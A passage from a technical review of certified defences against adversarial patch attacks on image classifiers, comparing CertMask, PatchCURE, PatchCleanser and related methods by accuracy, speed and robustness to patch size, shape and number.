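The rule fails at some patch positions even if the attacker only turns every uncovered prediction to "cat". It needs *exactly* $k$ masks to hide the patch, but the geometry guarantees only that *at least* $k$ do. In the 2% setting, the masks are 8 pixels apart vertically, and a 48-pixel mask contains a 32-pixel patch at 17 heights. At one height in eight, three rows of masks hide the patch instead of two, so at least nine masks hide it. The true label then appears at least nine times, and the rule returns the majority label, "cat".

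Like the proof for double masking, these attacks let the attacker choose the label whenever part of the patch is visible. But the first attack could well work on a real classifier too. With masks this close together, some that fail to hide the patch leave only a strip of it a few pixels wide, so the classifier may well output "dog". An ordinary patch could then push the count above six without the attacker planning it. Lyu and colleagues report only clean and certified accuracy, so their results don't show how often this happens under attack.

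### What CertMask's theorems establish

The paper's abstract says that it proves the coverage condition sufficient for certification. Its four theorems are about geometry:

- A mask hides a patch exactly when the patch's centre lies in the mask's inner zone.
- Covering a one-dimensional strip once takes at least a stated number of masks.
- Covering a two-dimensional image $k$ times also takes at least a stated number.
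- Repeating a single-cover grid $k$ times uses at most twice that minimum.

None of them mentions a classifier, a label or the counting rule. The paper defines certified accuracy as the share of images that pass its certification procedure, but does not state the procedure. The version that Lyu and colleagues published at AAAI 2026 has the same rule, theorems and gap.

The geometry does support a weaker guarantee. If the classifier is right on the clean image under each mask applied alone, the true label appears at least $k$ times on any patched version. As in Minority Reports, this guarantees either the right label or an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* calls the clean-image condition "One-Masking-Agreement" and uses it only for detection.

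The reported 75.5%, like the 74.3% for strict Minority Reports, is probably the share of images that meet this condition. A comparison in the CertMask paper supports this. With ViT against the 3% patch, using each mask once gives 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, and repeating the same grid six times gives identical results. Repeating a mask adds no information, so the results should match if the test only checks whether every one-mask prediction is right.

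Changing the count would not fix the rule, because two patched pictures with different correct labels can produce the same one-mask predictions, even if the classifier labels the clean version of each correctly with any one mask applied. Suppose two patch positions are so far apart that no mask hides both, all the masks over the first position give "dog", and all the other masks give "cat". These predictions could come from a picture of a dog with a patch in the first position or a picture of a cat with a patch in the second.

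One more run, with masks over both positions, can distinguish the two pictures. The patch is hidden in both cases, so a classifier with two-mask correctness labels the dog "dog" and the cat "cat". Challenger masking makes this comparison, and it needs fewer model runs than the other procedure with a proof of recovery. It still needs all 36 runs of round one. In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues reduce the computation for that round by masking internal features, so that the masked copies share some of it.

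## PatchCURE: masking features instead of pixels

PatchCURE saves time because the layers before its masks run only once per image. Its fastest version runs almost as fast as an undefended ViT and certifies 44.2% of ImageNet's validation images against the 2% patch. PatchGuard certifies 26.0% at a similar speed, while PatchCleanser certifies 61.1% but is about 90 times slower.

### Why the early layers need small receptive fields

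A ViT splits a 224×224 picture into 16×16-pixel blocks and turns each block into a list of numbers called a token, which gives 14×14 = 196 tokens. ViT-Base, the version used here, has 12 attention layers, and in each one every token takes in information from all the others. A 32×32 patch touches at most nine blocks, but after a single attention layer it can influence all 196 tokens. Once the corruption has spread this far, masking part of the feature map no longer removes it, as Xiang and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides.

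PatchCURE therefore gives the layers before the mask small receptive fields, so that a patch corrupts only some of the features. Ordinary layers after the mask then combine information from the whole picture. PatchGuard instead keeps receptive fields small through the last feature layer.

To label an image, the defence runs the early layers once and applies double masking to the resulting feature map. It reruns only the later layers for each mask or pair of masks.

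### How many features a patch can corrupt

The masks have to be large enough to hide every feature the patch can reach. Xiang and colleagues gave the formula for this in the PatchGuard paper, and PatchCURE reuses it:

$$p^f = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil.$$

Here $p$ is the patch's side length in pixels, $r$ is the side length of one feature's receptive field, and $s$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring receptive fields (in earlier formulas, $s$ was the stride of the masks). The result, $p^f$, is the largest number of neighbouring features that the patch can corrupt along one axis.

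The formula comes from counting where an overlapped receptive field can start. A patch that covers pixels $b$ to $b+p-1$ overlaps a receptive field if the field starts between pixels $b-r+1$ and $b+p-1$, inclusive. This range contains $p+r-1$ pixels. Receptive fields start every $s$ pixels, so at most $\lceil (p+r-1)/s \rceil$ of them can start within it.

For the ViT, Xiang and colleagues replace global attention in the early layers with local attention. They divide the 14×14 tokens into fixed groups, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. Because the groups are the same in every early layer, adding more of these layers does not enlarge the receptive field. They tried three group shapes, named by height and width in tokens.

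- **2×2 squares.** The receptive field is 32×32 pixels and the groups are 32 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch corrupts up to $\lceil 63/32 \rceil = 2$ groups along each axis, or 4 of the 49 groups.
- **14×1 columns.** Each column is 16 pixels wide and runs the full height of the picture, so only the horizontal axis matters. The patch corrupts up to $\lceil 47/16 \rceil = 3$ of the 14 columns.
- **14×2 double columns.** Each is 32 pixels wide, and the patch corrupts up to $\lceil 63/32 \rceil = 2$ of the 7.

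By default, PatchCURE moves its masks one group at a time, so each mask only has to be as large as the area the patch can corrupt.

| Group of tokens | Groups in the picture | Groups hidden by one mask | Masks | Share hidden by one mask | Most hidden by two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 49 | 4 | 36 | 8% | 16% |
| 14×1 | 14 | 3 | 12 | 21% | 43% |
| 14×2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 29% | 57% |

With 2×2 groups, the masks correspond to 64×64 pixels and there are 36 of them, as in PatchCleanser's standard setting. With double columns there are only six masks, but two of them together can hide more than half of the image. A group's features contain no information about the rest of the image, so masking them removes as much information as blanking out the same area of the image.

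### Building the early layers

Local attention over seven double columns of 28 tokens each compares 2,646 pairs of tokens, while global attention over all 196 tokens compares 19,110. In practice this brings little or no speedup, because rearranging the tokens into groups also takes time. With local attention in all 12 layers and no defence, the ViT processes 195.2 images a second with double columns and 166.7 with 2×2 squares, compared with 191.7 for the ordinary ViT.

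The effect on accuracy is larger. The ordinary ViT labels 83.7% of the ImageNet images correctly. With local attention throughout, accuracy drops to 79.4% for double columns, 77.4% for single columns and 72.7% for 2×2 squares.

For convolutional networks, PatchCURE uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that PatchGuard also uses. BagNet shrinks many of the filters that combine neighbouring features, so each feature depends on a square of only 17, 33 or 45 pixels a side, depending on the version. Neighbouring receptive fields start 8 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily. For a 32-pixel patch, the formula gives 6, 8 and 10 corrupted features along each axis for the three versions, so the 17-pixel version has up to 36 in total.

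BagNet also keeps more features than ResNet-50, which makes it slower. Without a defence, it processes about 190 images a second, compared with 295.5 for ResNet-50. PatchCURE with BagNet processes 115 to 137 images a second, with a clean accuracy of 65.4–72.4%. The ViT versions are therefore the better choice in most cases.

### The proof in two parts

PatchCURE's guarantee combines the receptive-field formula with the double-masking theorem. Here $G$ denotes the early layers, $H$ the later layers, and $f = G(x)$ the feature map of the clean image $x$.

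The first part turns an attack on the image into an attack on the features. Let $\mathcal{A}^f(f)$ be the set of all feature maps that agree with $f$ except within one window of the size given by the formula, where they can have any values. Then

$$x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; G(x') \in \mathcal{A}^f(f).$$

This holds because the patch doesn't touch the receptive field of any feature outside the window. $G$ computes each of those features from the same pixels in both images, so its value is the same.

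The second part applies the double-masking theorem to the feature map, with $H$ as the classifier. If the feature masks cover every possible window, and $H$ gives the true label $y$ on the clean feature map under every pair of masks, then double masking returns $y$ for every feature map in $\mathcal{A}^f(f)$. By the first part, that set includes the feature map of every attacked image, so the defence returns $y$ for every attacked image.

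The theorem holds for masked features as well as masked pixels because its proof requires only that the attacked and clean inputs be identical once a mask hides the corrupted part.

The certificate is somewhat conservative because $\mathcal{A}^f(f)$ allows values inside the window that no real patch could produce. These extra values can prevent an image from being certified, but they can't make a certificate wrong.

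In the first part, every step before the mask must keep the groups separate, because even one operation that averaged over the whole picture would let the patch affect every feature. An ordinary ViT has an extra "class token" that gathers information from all the blocks. If the groups shared this token, it would spread corruption between them, so the PatchCURE implementation has to add and remove class tokens when it rearranges the other tokens into groups.

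### Where to split the network

The main setting, $k$, is the number of attention layers that run before the masks, and it ranges from 0 to 12 for ViT-Base. It is unrelated to the earlier $k$, which set the number of masks.

At $k = 0$ there are no early layers, so the defence masks its input and runs the whole network for every mask. This is the same as PatchCleanser except for the choice of masks. At $k = 12$ all the attention layers run once, and only an averaging step and one linear layer are repeated for each mask. These steps are so fast that even dozens of repetitions add little to the runtime.

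The settings in between are easy to compare by counting how many times the defence runs a layer. With $N$ masks, the first round takes

$$k + N(12 - k)$$

layer runs, compared with 12 for an undefended ViT. With double columns, $N = 6$, so the total is 72 at $k = 0$, 42 at $k = 6$, 17 at $k = 11$ and 12 at $k = 12$. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 432.

By this count, $k = 6$ should take 3.5 times the computation of the undefended network. Xiang and colleagues estimate 76.3 billion operations per image, against 17.6 billion for the undefended network, a ratio of 4.3. The second round of masks, which the formula leaves out, probably accounts for most of the difference.

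The more masks there are, the more computation it takes to move the split earlier in the network. Each layer moved from before the masks to after them adds 5 layer runs with double columns and 35 with 2×2 squares. Even at $k = 11$, 2×2 squares would need 47 layer runs, about four times the undefended total.

The defender has to choose $k$ before training. Xiang and colleagues start from a ViT pretrained to fill in missing parts of images and fine-tune it on ImageNet with random masks over the features at layer $k$. Each value of $k$ therefore needs its own trained model, and a running system can't simply change $k$ to run faster.

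### Results for the 2% patch

The table gives selected results on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues measured the speeds on clean images in batches of four, using one NVIDIA RTX A4000 workstation graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2, $k=12$ | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 14×1, $k=12$ | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
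| PatchCURE, 2×2, $k=12$ | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2, $k=11$ | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2, $k=10$ | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2, $k=6$ | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2, $k=0$ | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, 14×1, $k=0$ | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE, 2×2, $k=0$ | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
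| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| Smoothed ViT, faster setting | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |

At $k = 12$, the three ViT versions have 17 to 24 points higher clean accuracy than PatchGuard and 18 to 21 points higher certified accuracy, at roughly the same speed. Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the better network, but not most of the gain in certified accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard's procedure on the same ViT with double columns, it reached 76.9% clean accuracy but certified only 23.1% of the images, while PatchCURE certifies 44.2% with that network. Across the six networks they tried this way, double masking certified 14 to 21 points more than PatchGuard's procedure.

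The likely reason is that PatchGuard's certification condition is harder for the true label to meet. PatchGuard adds up the evidence for each label across the feature map, leaving out the window that contributes most to that label. In the worst case, the patch wipes out the true label's evidence in one window, and the defence then discards that label's strongest remaining window. A wrong label may lose only the evidence in the patched window. For the prediction to be certified, the true label must therefore outscore wrong labels that are missing one window while it is missing two. Double masking removes the same two windows for every label before comparing them.

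The fast versions also do well against the slower defences that vote on bands of the image. ECViT, the best of these in the PatchCURE comparison, certifies 41.7% of the ImageNet images at 2.25 images a second. PatchCURE's advantage in certified accuracy doesn't extend to CIFAR-10, where the 14×2 version at $k = 12$ certifies 67.6% of images and ECViT certifies 76.4%, again at about 2 images a second.

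### Where the lost certificates go

The fast versions of PatchCURE certify far fewer images than PatchCleanser. With double columns at $k = 12$, PatchCURE certifies 44.2% of images, 17 points below the 61.1% that PatchCleanser certifies in its most robust setting. Even the 14×1 version is 14 points below that setting.

Most of the certified accuracy lost with double columns is due to the shape of the masks. At $k = 0$, switching from 2×2 squares to double columns makes the defence about ten times faster but lowers certified accuracy from 61.6% to 47.8%. Moving the split from $k = 0$ to $k = 12$ then makes it almost ten times faster again and lowers certified accuracy by only another 3.6 points.

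Keeping the 2×2 squares also lowers certified accuracy, by 14.8 points to 46.8% at $k = 12$. Their masks hide little of the picture, but each feature is computed from only a 32×32 square of it. The defender has to accept either large masks or features computed from small regions, and in these results either choice lowers certified accuracy by about 14 points.

The settings in between gain little certified accuracy for the speed they lose. Going from 14×1 at $k = 12$ to 14×2 at $k = 0$ makes the defence nine times slower and raises certified accuracy by only 0.7 points. The main gain is in clean accuracy, which rises from 76.3% to 82.2%. Certified accuracy in the table passes 50% only at 12.5 images a second or less. Xiang and colleagues also plot combinations of group shape and split that they don't list, and some of these may do better.

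The PatchCURE paper describes its method as the best defence at every level of efficiency, which is true only if PatchCleanser counts as a version of PatchCURE. PatchCURE with single columns at $k = 0$ is slower than PatchCleanser's faster setting and certifies fewer images. PatchCleanser's faster setting needs about 12 times the computation of an undefended ViT, so it presumably uses nine masks, which hide less of the picture than full-height columns do.

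Wide masks reduce certified accuracy more on SVHN, the house-number dataset. PatchCURE with double columns at $k = 6$ has 95.7% clean accuracy there but certifies only 33.8% of images. PatchCleanser with ViT certified 71.7% in its own paper, against a slightly larger patch but with more pretraining data. A digit is often narrower than two double columns, so a single mask can hide it entirely.

A system that can tolerate alarms can use PatchCURE with Minority Reports instead of double masking. With double columns at $k = 12$, this version certifies 64.7% of ImageNet images at 196.8 images a second. Minority Reports on an ordinary ViT certifies 74.3%, but at 2.5 images a second. Clean accuracy again equals certified accuracy, so more than a third of unattacked images get a false alarm or a wrong label.

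### Choosing a setting from a speed requirement

In Xiang and colleagues' results, both clean and certified accuracy fall as $k$ grows, so the defender should use the smallest $k$ that meets the speed requirement, although they advise using the largest. A system that has to process 30 images a second can use double columns at $k = 6$. Raising $k$ to 12 would make it faster than it needs to be and lower clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy by 3.3 points.

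Group shape matters too, and the best choice may depend on whether the defender values clean or certified accuracy more. The next table applies this to the results above. Each cell gives the setting, then clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Images per second needed | Best clean accuracy | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14×2, $k=12$: 78.3 / 44.2 | 14×1, $k=12$: 76.3 / 47.1 |
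| 100 | 14×2, $k=11$: 79.1 / 45.9 | 14×1, $k=12$: 76.3 / 47.1 |
| 60 | 14×2, $k=10$: 79.8 / 46.2 | 14×1, $k=12$: 76.3 / 47.1 |
| 30 | 14×2, $k=6$: 81.8 / 47.5 | 14×2, $k=6$: 81.8 / 47.5 |
| 10 | 14×2, $k=0$: 82.2 / 47.8 | PatchCleanser, faster setting: 82.0 / 55.1 |
| 2 | 2×2, $k=0$: 82.5 / 61.6 | 2×2, $k=0$: 82.5 / 61.6 |

At 60 images a second, for example, the defender can gain either 3.5 points of clean accuracy or 0.9 points of certified accuracy. Most defenders would probably choose the clean accuracy. At 10 images a second, PatchCleanser is clearly better, because it gains 7.3 points of certified accuracy and loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy.

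A larger network is another option. ViT-Large has 24 attention layers. With double columns and all 24 layers before the masks, it processes 58.0 images a second, with 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy. ViT-Base at $k = 9$ is about as fast and has similar clean accuracy (80.0%), but its certified accuracy is a percentage point lower. ViT-Large needs 1,203 MB of graphics memory, compared with 516 MB for ViT-Base.

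These speeds apply to one card, and the ratios between them also depend on whether the system processes images in batches or one at a time. In batches of four, PatchCleanser is 91 times slower than the undefended ViT. For single images, Xiang and colleagues measured a delay of 460.6 ms for PatchCleanser and 7.5 ms for the undefended ViT, a 61-fold difference. The fastest PatchCURE version took 10.3 ms, over a third longer than the undefended ViT, although its throughput was only 1% lower. Throughput includes the time for loading images, which may hide some of the difference. The delay matters more for a car or a robot that has to react to each image. Xiang and colleagues leave tests on small embedded devices to future work.

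A system with a strict deadline also has to allow for attacks that force extra work in round two. Six masks produce at most 21 different masked copies, counting single masks and pairs. At $k = 6$, the defence would need $6 + 21 \times 6 = 132$ layer runs instead of 42, about three times as many. At $k = 12$, an attacker can add almost no work, because only the final averaging and linear steps run again. This is a good reason to choose $k = 12$ for a system that must never miss a deadline, even if a smaller $k$ is fast enough on clean images.

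As with PatchCleanser, a small test sample can give a misleading certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues' instructions for reproducing their results include a quick test of the double-column version on 100 images. The expected certified accuracy is 53%, almost nine points above the 44.2% for the full validation set. On the full set, they expect results on other hardware to differ by less than one point.

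PatchCURE takes more work to adopt than PatchCleanser, which can wrap a trained classifier without access to its internal features. Lyu and colleagues object to small-receptive-field defences because these depend on the network's internal structure, and the objection applies to PatchCURE whenever $k$ is above 0. Zhou and colleagues, who built MRCert on PatchCURE's code, describe that code as closely tied to its customised ViT and BagNet. A defender with a different network has to restrict its early layers, work out their receptive fields and retrain it. The choice of setting depends on the largest patch the defender expects, because the fast versions with double columns lose certificates especially quickly as patches grow.

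## When the patch's size or shape is not known

Double masking's guarantee no longer holds if the patch is even one pixel larger than assumed. In the standard setting, with 64-pixel masks at a stride of 33, a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 runs to pixel 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The proof fails because it requires at least one mask to hide the whole patch.

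### A missing proof and a successful attack

An attack can still fail where the proof doesn't hold. The first mask leaves only a column of the patch visible, one pixel wide and 33 pixels high. Suppose this column is too small to change the label, whichever second mask the defence adds. If the classifier also has two-mask correctness on the clean image, double masking still returns the true label, just as it would if the first mask hid the whole patch.

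The danger grows with the size of the patch. The table gives geometric results for square patches when the defender keeps the 36 masks made for a 32×32 patch. The last column gives the number of patch pixels left visible by the mask that covers the most of the patch, when the patch is in the best position for the attacker.

| Actual patch | Positions that no mask fully hides | Patch pixels still visible |
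|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0% | 0 |
| 33×33 | 4% | 65 |
| 40×40 | 34% | 304 |
| 48×48 | 67% | 704 |
| 64×64 | 99.9% | 1,792 |

With a 64×64 patch, the attacker can keep 1,792 pixels visible under every mask, more than the 1,024 in the patch the defender planned for. In the experiment described earlier, 1,024-pixel patches made the undefended ViT misclassify all 1,000 test images. Fooling the defended classifier is harder because the patch has to work under many masks at once, but an attacker can train it under random masks, just as Brown and colleagues trained theirs on many scenes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch size undermines PatchCleanser. Their experiments on wrong estimates cover only overestimates, so it is not known how quickly accuracy under attack would fall if the size were underestimated.

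The second column matters little if the attacker can edit the image file, since they can then choose the worst position. It matters more for a sticker on a street sign, because the sticker's position relative to the masks shifts between video frames and the attacker can't aim for a gap one pixel wide. The sticker's size in the image also changes with distance. A sticker that spans 32 pixels at 20 metres spans 33 at 19.4 metres and 64 at 10 metres, so the defender's size estimate has to hold at the shortest distance at which the system still relies on the label.

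### The price of a cautious estimate

The obvious precaution is to assume the patch is larger than expected. Xiang and colleagues tested this with a 32×32 patch on ImageNet, increasing the assumed area in steps to four times the actual area. Clean accuracy barely changed, but certified accuracy fell gradually.

The PatchCleanser paper describes the impact of overestimating the patch size as small, which is fair for clean accuracy but not for certified accuracy. Overestimating the area of a 32×32 patch by a factor of four means using masks made for a 64×64 patch. The two-mask check depends only on the masks, so the defence certifies the same images whether the real patch is 32 or 64 pixels wide. PatchCleanser with ViT certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images for 64×64 patches, compared with 62.1% for 32×32. Doubling the assumed width therefore lowers certified accuracy by 16 percentage points, though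 the result is still well above the 26.0% that PatchGuard certifies with no safety margin.

A finer check could recover some of the loss. When masks made for a 64×64 patch are used against a 32×32 one, over 90% of the patch positions lie inside at least two masks. For each position, the proof needs only one covering mask whose pairs all give the right label, so an image with a few wrong pairs might still be safe from every 32×32 patch.

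Certified accuracy falls to 20.5% against a 112×112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. With 36 masks, each mask measures 130×130 pixels, and a pair can hide 65% of the image. Clean accuracy is still above 80%, so ordinary tests again don't show the drop. Clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, when the patch measures 192×192 pixels and each mask hides 77% of the image.

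Each of these percentages comes from a different mask set. A deployed system uses only one, so it can't achieve both 62.1% against small patches and 46.1% against large ones.

*PatchDEMUX* found a similar pattern for images with several labels. Average precision on clean images fell from 85.7% with the smallest assumed patch to 70.0% with the largest. Certified average precision held up fairly well for patches of up to 2% of the image, declined once patches reached about 8%, and was close to zero at 32%.

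Lyu and colleagues report a much steeper decline for PatchCleanser, to nearly 0% as the patch grows from 30 to 130 pixels. PatchCleanser fixes its masks before it sees any image, so their explanation, that it adapts the masks to each image and places them at random, is wrong. Their curve is probably too low for at least some of the larger sizes, since the original PatchCleanser paper reports 20.5% at 112 pixels.

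### Why PatchCURE's column masks fail sooner

PatchCURE's fast versions are more sensitive to patch size. Xiang and colleagues tested patches of up to 192×192 pixels and found that certified accuracy fell fastest for double columns with all 12 attention layers before the masks. It fell more slowly for the version with 2×2 squares, and most slowly for PatchCleanser.

They attribute this to the size of the receptive fields. The columns are as tall as the picture, so even a small patch forces the defence to discard everything above and below it. A 64-pixel patch can touch three of the seven double columns, so two masks can hide six. The next table shows the largest share of the picture, or of the feature map, that two masks can hide together. The PatchCleanser figures are for 36 masks.

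| Patch | PatchCleanser | PatchCURE, 2×2 | PatchCURE, 14×1 | PatchCURE, 14×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 16% | 16% | 43% | 57% |
| 48×48 | 24% | 37% | 57% | 86% |
| 64×64 | 32% | 37% | 71% | 86% |
| 96×96 | 54% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 112×112 | 65% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

At 100%, the certificate is practically worthless, because the later layers receive the same blank feature map for every picture and give it the same label. Only pictures of that one class can pass the two-mask check, and they make up at most 0.1% of the images on ImageNet. Double columns reach 100% with a 66-pixel patch, which can touch four of the seven columns, and single columns reach it with an 82-pixel patch.

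Defences that vote on vertical bands have a similar limit. A patch $p$ pixels wide can touch $p + b - 1$ bands of width $b$. With 19-pixel bands, a 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 bands, which gives the attacker a majority. CostCert (Zhou et al.) reports that certified accuracy fell to zero at this patch size for both versions of PatchGuard tested.

Square masks avoid the limit because two of them can't cover the whole image unless one already does. That is a good reason to prefer 2×2 squares in PatchCURE when the patch size is uncertain. The squares certify about as many images as single columns against the 2% patch, though with lower clean accuracy.

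### Shapes that fit and shapes that don't

A rectangular mask hides a patch exactly when it hides the patch's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the patch, so the patch's area doesn't matter. With masks made for a 32×32 square, the guarantee also covers a disc 32 pixels across, a triangle 32 pixels wide and high, and two separate specks that both fit inside one such square. It doesn't cover an 8×128 strip, which has the same area as the square but is twice as long as any mask.

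Rotating a patch is enough to break the assumption about its size and shape. A 32×32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees has a bounding box about 46 pixels wide. To allow for any angle, the defender has to plan for a 46×46 patch, which enlarges each of the 36 masks from 64×64 to 75×75 pixels.

If the patch may be any rectangle up to a given area, a single mask size is no longer practical. Xiang and colleagues showed that six shapes are enough to contain every rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224×224 image, or 501 pixels. There are thousands of these rectangles, from 1×224 to 22×22. A patch at least 6 pixels high, for example, can be at most 83 pixels wide (501/6, rounded down), so a 12×83 rectangle contains every patch between 6 and 12 pixels high. The same argument gives the other shapes.

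The table lists them, height first. The last two columns apply the mask formulas with a budget of six masks along each axis.

| Patch height | Greatest width | Shape that contains it | Mask | Hidden by one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5×224 | 41×224 | 18% |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12×83 | 47×106 | 10% |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23×38 | 56×69 | 8% |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39×20 | 69×54 | 7% |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84×12 | 107×47 | 10% |
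| 85–224 | 5 | 224×5 | 224×41 | 18% |

The defence combines all these masks into one covering set and runs double masking as usual. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image to 49.8% against any rectangular patch of the same area. It fell from 92.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 91.8% on ImageNette.

Strips need the largest masks. For a patch 5 pixels high, six masks along the vertical axis need a stride of 37, so each must be 5 + 37 − 1 = 41 pixels high. The patch may span the full width of the image, so each mask must too, which hides 18% of the image, compared with 6% for a mask that covers a 22×22 square patch. Two parallel strip masks can hide 37% of the image, and the classifier must also be correct when a horizontal mask crosses a vertical one.

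More masks would help here. With a budget of 36 along the vertical axis, the formulas give 32 strips, each 11 pixels high and hiding 5% of the image. But the six shapes in the table already need 156 masks, so an unattacked image takes 156 classifier runs and certifying an image takes up to 12,246, compared with 36 and 666 for squares.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the extra masks make it harder for a wrong minority label to pass round two. The difference is only six images out of 500, so it could also be chance.

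The six shapes still don't cover every patch of 1% area. A diagonal line one pixel wide from corner to corner has 224 pixels, less than half of 1% of the image, but its bounding box is the whole image. Stopping it would take diagonal masks. The definition of a covering set allows them, but the formulas only give upright rectangles.

Some other defences depend less on the exact shape. Chiang and colleagues report that their certified models' robustness carried over to patch shapes other than the one used in training. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) trained BagCert against patches of varying size and aspect ratio. Voting on vertical bands, by contrast, offers no protection against a horizontal strip across the picture, because even a strip one pixel high touches every band.

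### Several patches

A second patch can be much more dangerous than a slightly oversized one. Suppose an attacker places two patches far apart, each able to make the classifier predict "cat" on its own. Every mask made for a single patch leaves at least one of them visible, so all 36 predictions are "cat" and the defence returns that label in the first round.

To handle $K$ patches, Xiang and colleagues combine the masks. If each patch lies inside some mask, some combination of $K$ masks hides them all. Double masking can treat each combination as one mask that covers several regions, and the same proof applies. The certificate now requires the right label under every pair of combinations, which means under every set of up to $2K$ masks. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues state the same rule for two patches: detecting the attack takes two masks, and recovering the label takes four.

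With $N$ masks, the number of distinct images to check is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2K} \binom{N}{j}.$$

For 36 masks and two patches, this adds up to 36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711. Round one also has more combinations, which slows the defence on every image, attacked or not.

| Patches | Masked copies in round one | Masked copies to certify an image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 |
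| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |

ViT took a measured 16.7 ms per run, so the first round alone would take about 11 seconds per image for two patches and over two minutes for three. Certifying 500 images against two patches could take 33 million runs, as many as certifying the whole ImageNet validation set against one patch. This is probably why the published two-patch test used only 500 images.

In that test, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of the ImageNet images against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases, but four masks for 1% squares can hide about a quarter of the picture, while two masks for a 2% square hide at most 16%. The drop was similar on CIFAR-10 (from 91.2% to 76.6%) and smaller on ImageNette (from 95.6% to 89.2%).

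The extra combinations slow PatchCURE much less if all the attention layers run before the masks, because each combination then adds very little work. With 2×2 squares, Xiang and colleagues certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32×32 patches at 164.6 images a second, about the same speed as for one patch. Certified accuracy was 12 points lower than against one patch, and clean accuracy was 72.0%. Each patch covers 2% of the image, so the result isn't directly comparable with PatchCleanser's 45.8%. But this version of PatchCURE is a usable option for a system that has to expect two patches and can't wait 11 seconds for an answer.

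### Is it fair to assume a bound?

Xiang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that other robustness proofs also make assumptions about the attack. For example, training methods that protect a network against small changes to every pixel assume a way to measure those changes and a limit on their size.

A proof does need some bound. An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and "dog" would then be the wrong answer. But a bound on patch size is harder to justify than a bound on small changes to every pixel. Someone who alters every pixel slightly usually wants the change to go unnoticed, which limits how large it can be. A sticker is visible anyway, and printing a larger one takes no skill.

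The limit therefore has to come from the setting where the system is used. For example, somebody would presumably remove a sticker that covered half a road sign. *PatchDEMUX* uses this kind of argument to set aside patches of 32% or more, which a person could easily detect. Between the usual 2% test and the size at which a person would step in, there are patch sizes for which PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls from 62.1% to as low as 20.5%. To judge a defence for a system that nobody watches, the defender needs the figures for these larger patches as well as the 2% patch.

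### Methods that assume less

Some voting-based defences need no estimate of the patch size to run. Levine and Feizi's method uses the same bands for every patch, and the tester needs the size only to compute the certificate. The winning label is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of bands the patch can touch, so each test image has its own largest certified patch. This removes the risk of choosing masks that are too small, but the certified accuracy is far below PatchCleanser's.

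Several recent proofs still depend on assumptions about the patch's size or shape. MRCert's guarantee covers only a set of patch regions that the defender defines beforehand. HiCert, the detection method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, covers patches up to a given size. Lyu and colleagues leave unknown sizes to future work.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the patch be a rectangle. Its method, PREMAP2, searches for sets of inputs that are all provably labelled correctly, and measures what share of the allowed inputs they cover. In one example, a jagged triangle of light, like a sunbeam, falls on a stop sign, and each pixel in the triangle can be anything from its original brightness to pure white. PREMAP2 keeps subdividing the allowed inputs until the proved share approaches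 a target of 90%. If it stops early, the share proved so far remains valid.

This is a proof for an irregular shape, but the triangle's outline and position are fixed in advance, whereas PatchCleanser's certificate covers every position. A proved share of 90% also leaves 10% of the possible light patterns unproved. That may be acceptable when the patterns come from sunlight, but an attacker would look for the worst one.

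Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Masking*, make no assumptions about the patch's size, shape or position, but they also give no proof of robustness. Their defence uses CRAFT, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into recurring visual patterns, or "concepts", and ranks them by their influence on the label. They expect a patch to show up in the most influential concepts, so the defence blurs the 5% of pixels where each of the top two is most active.

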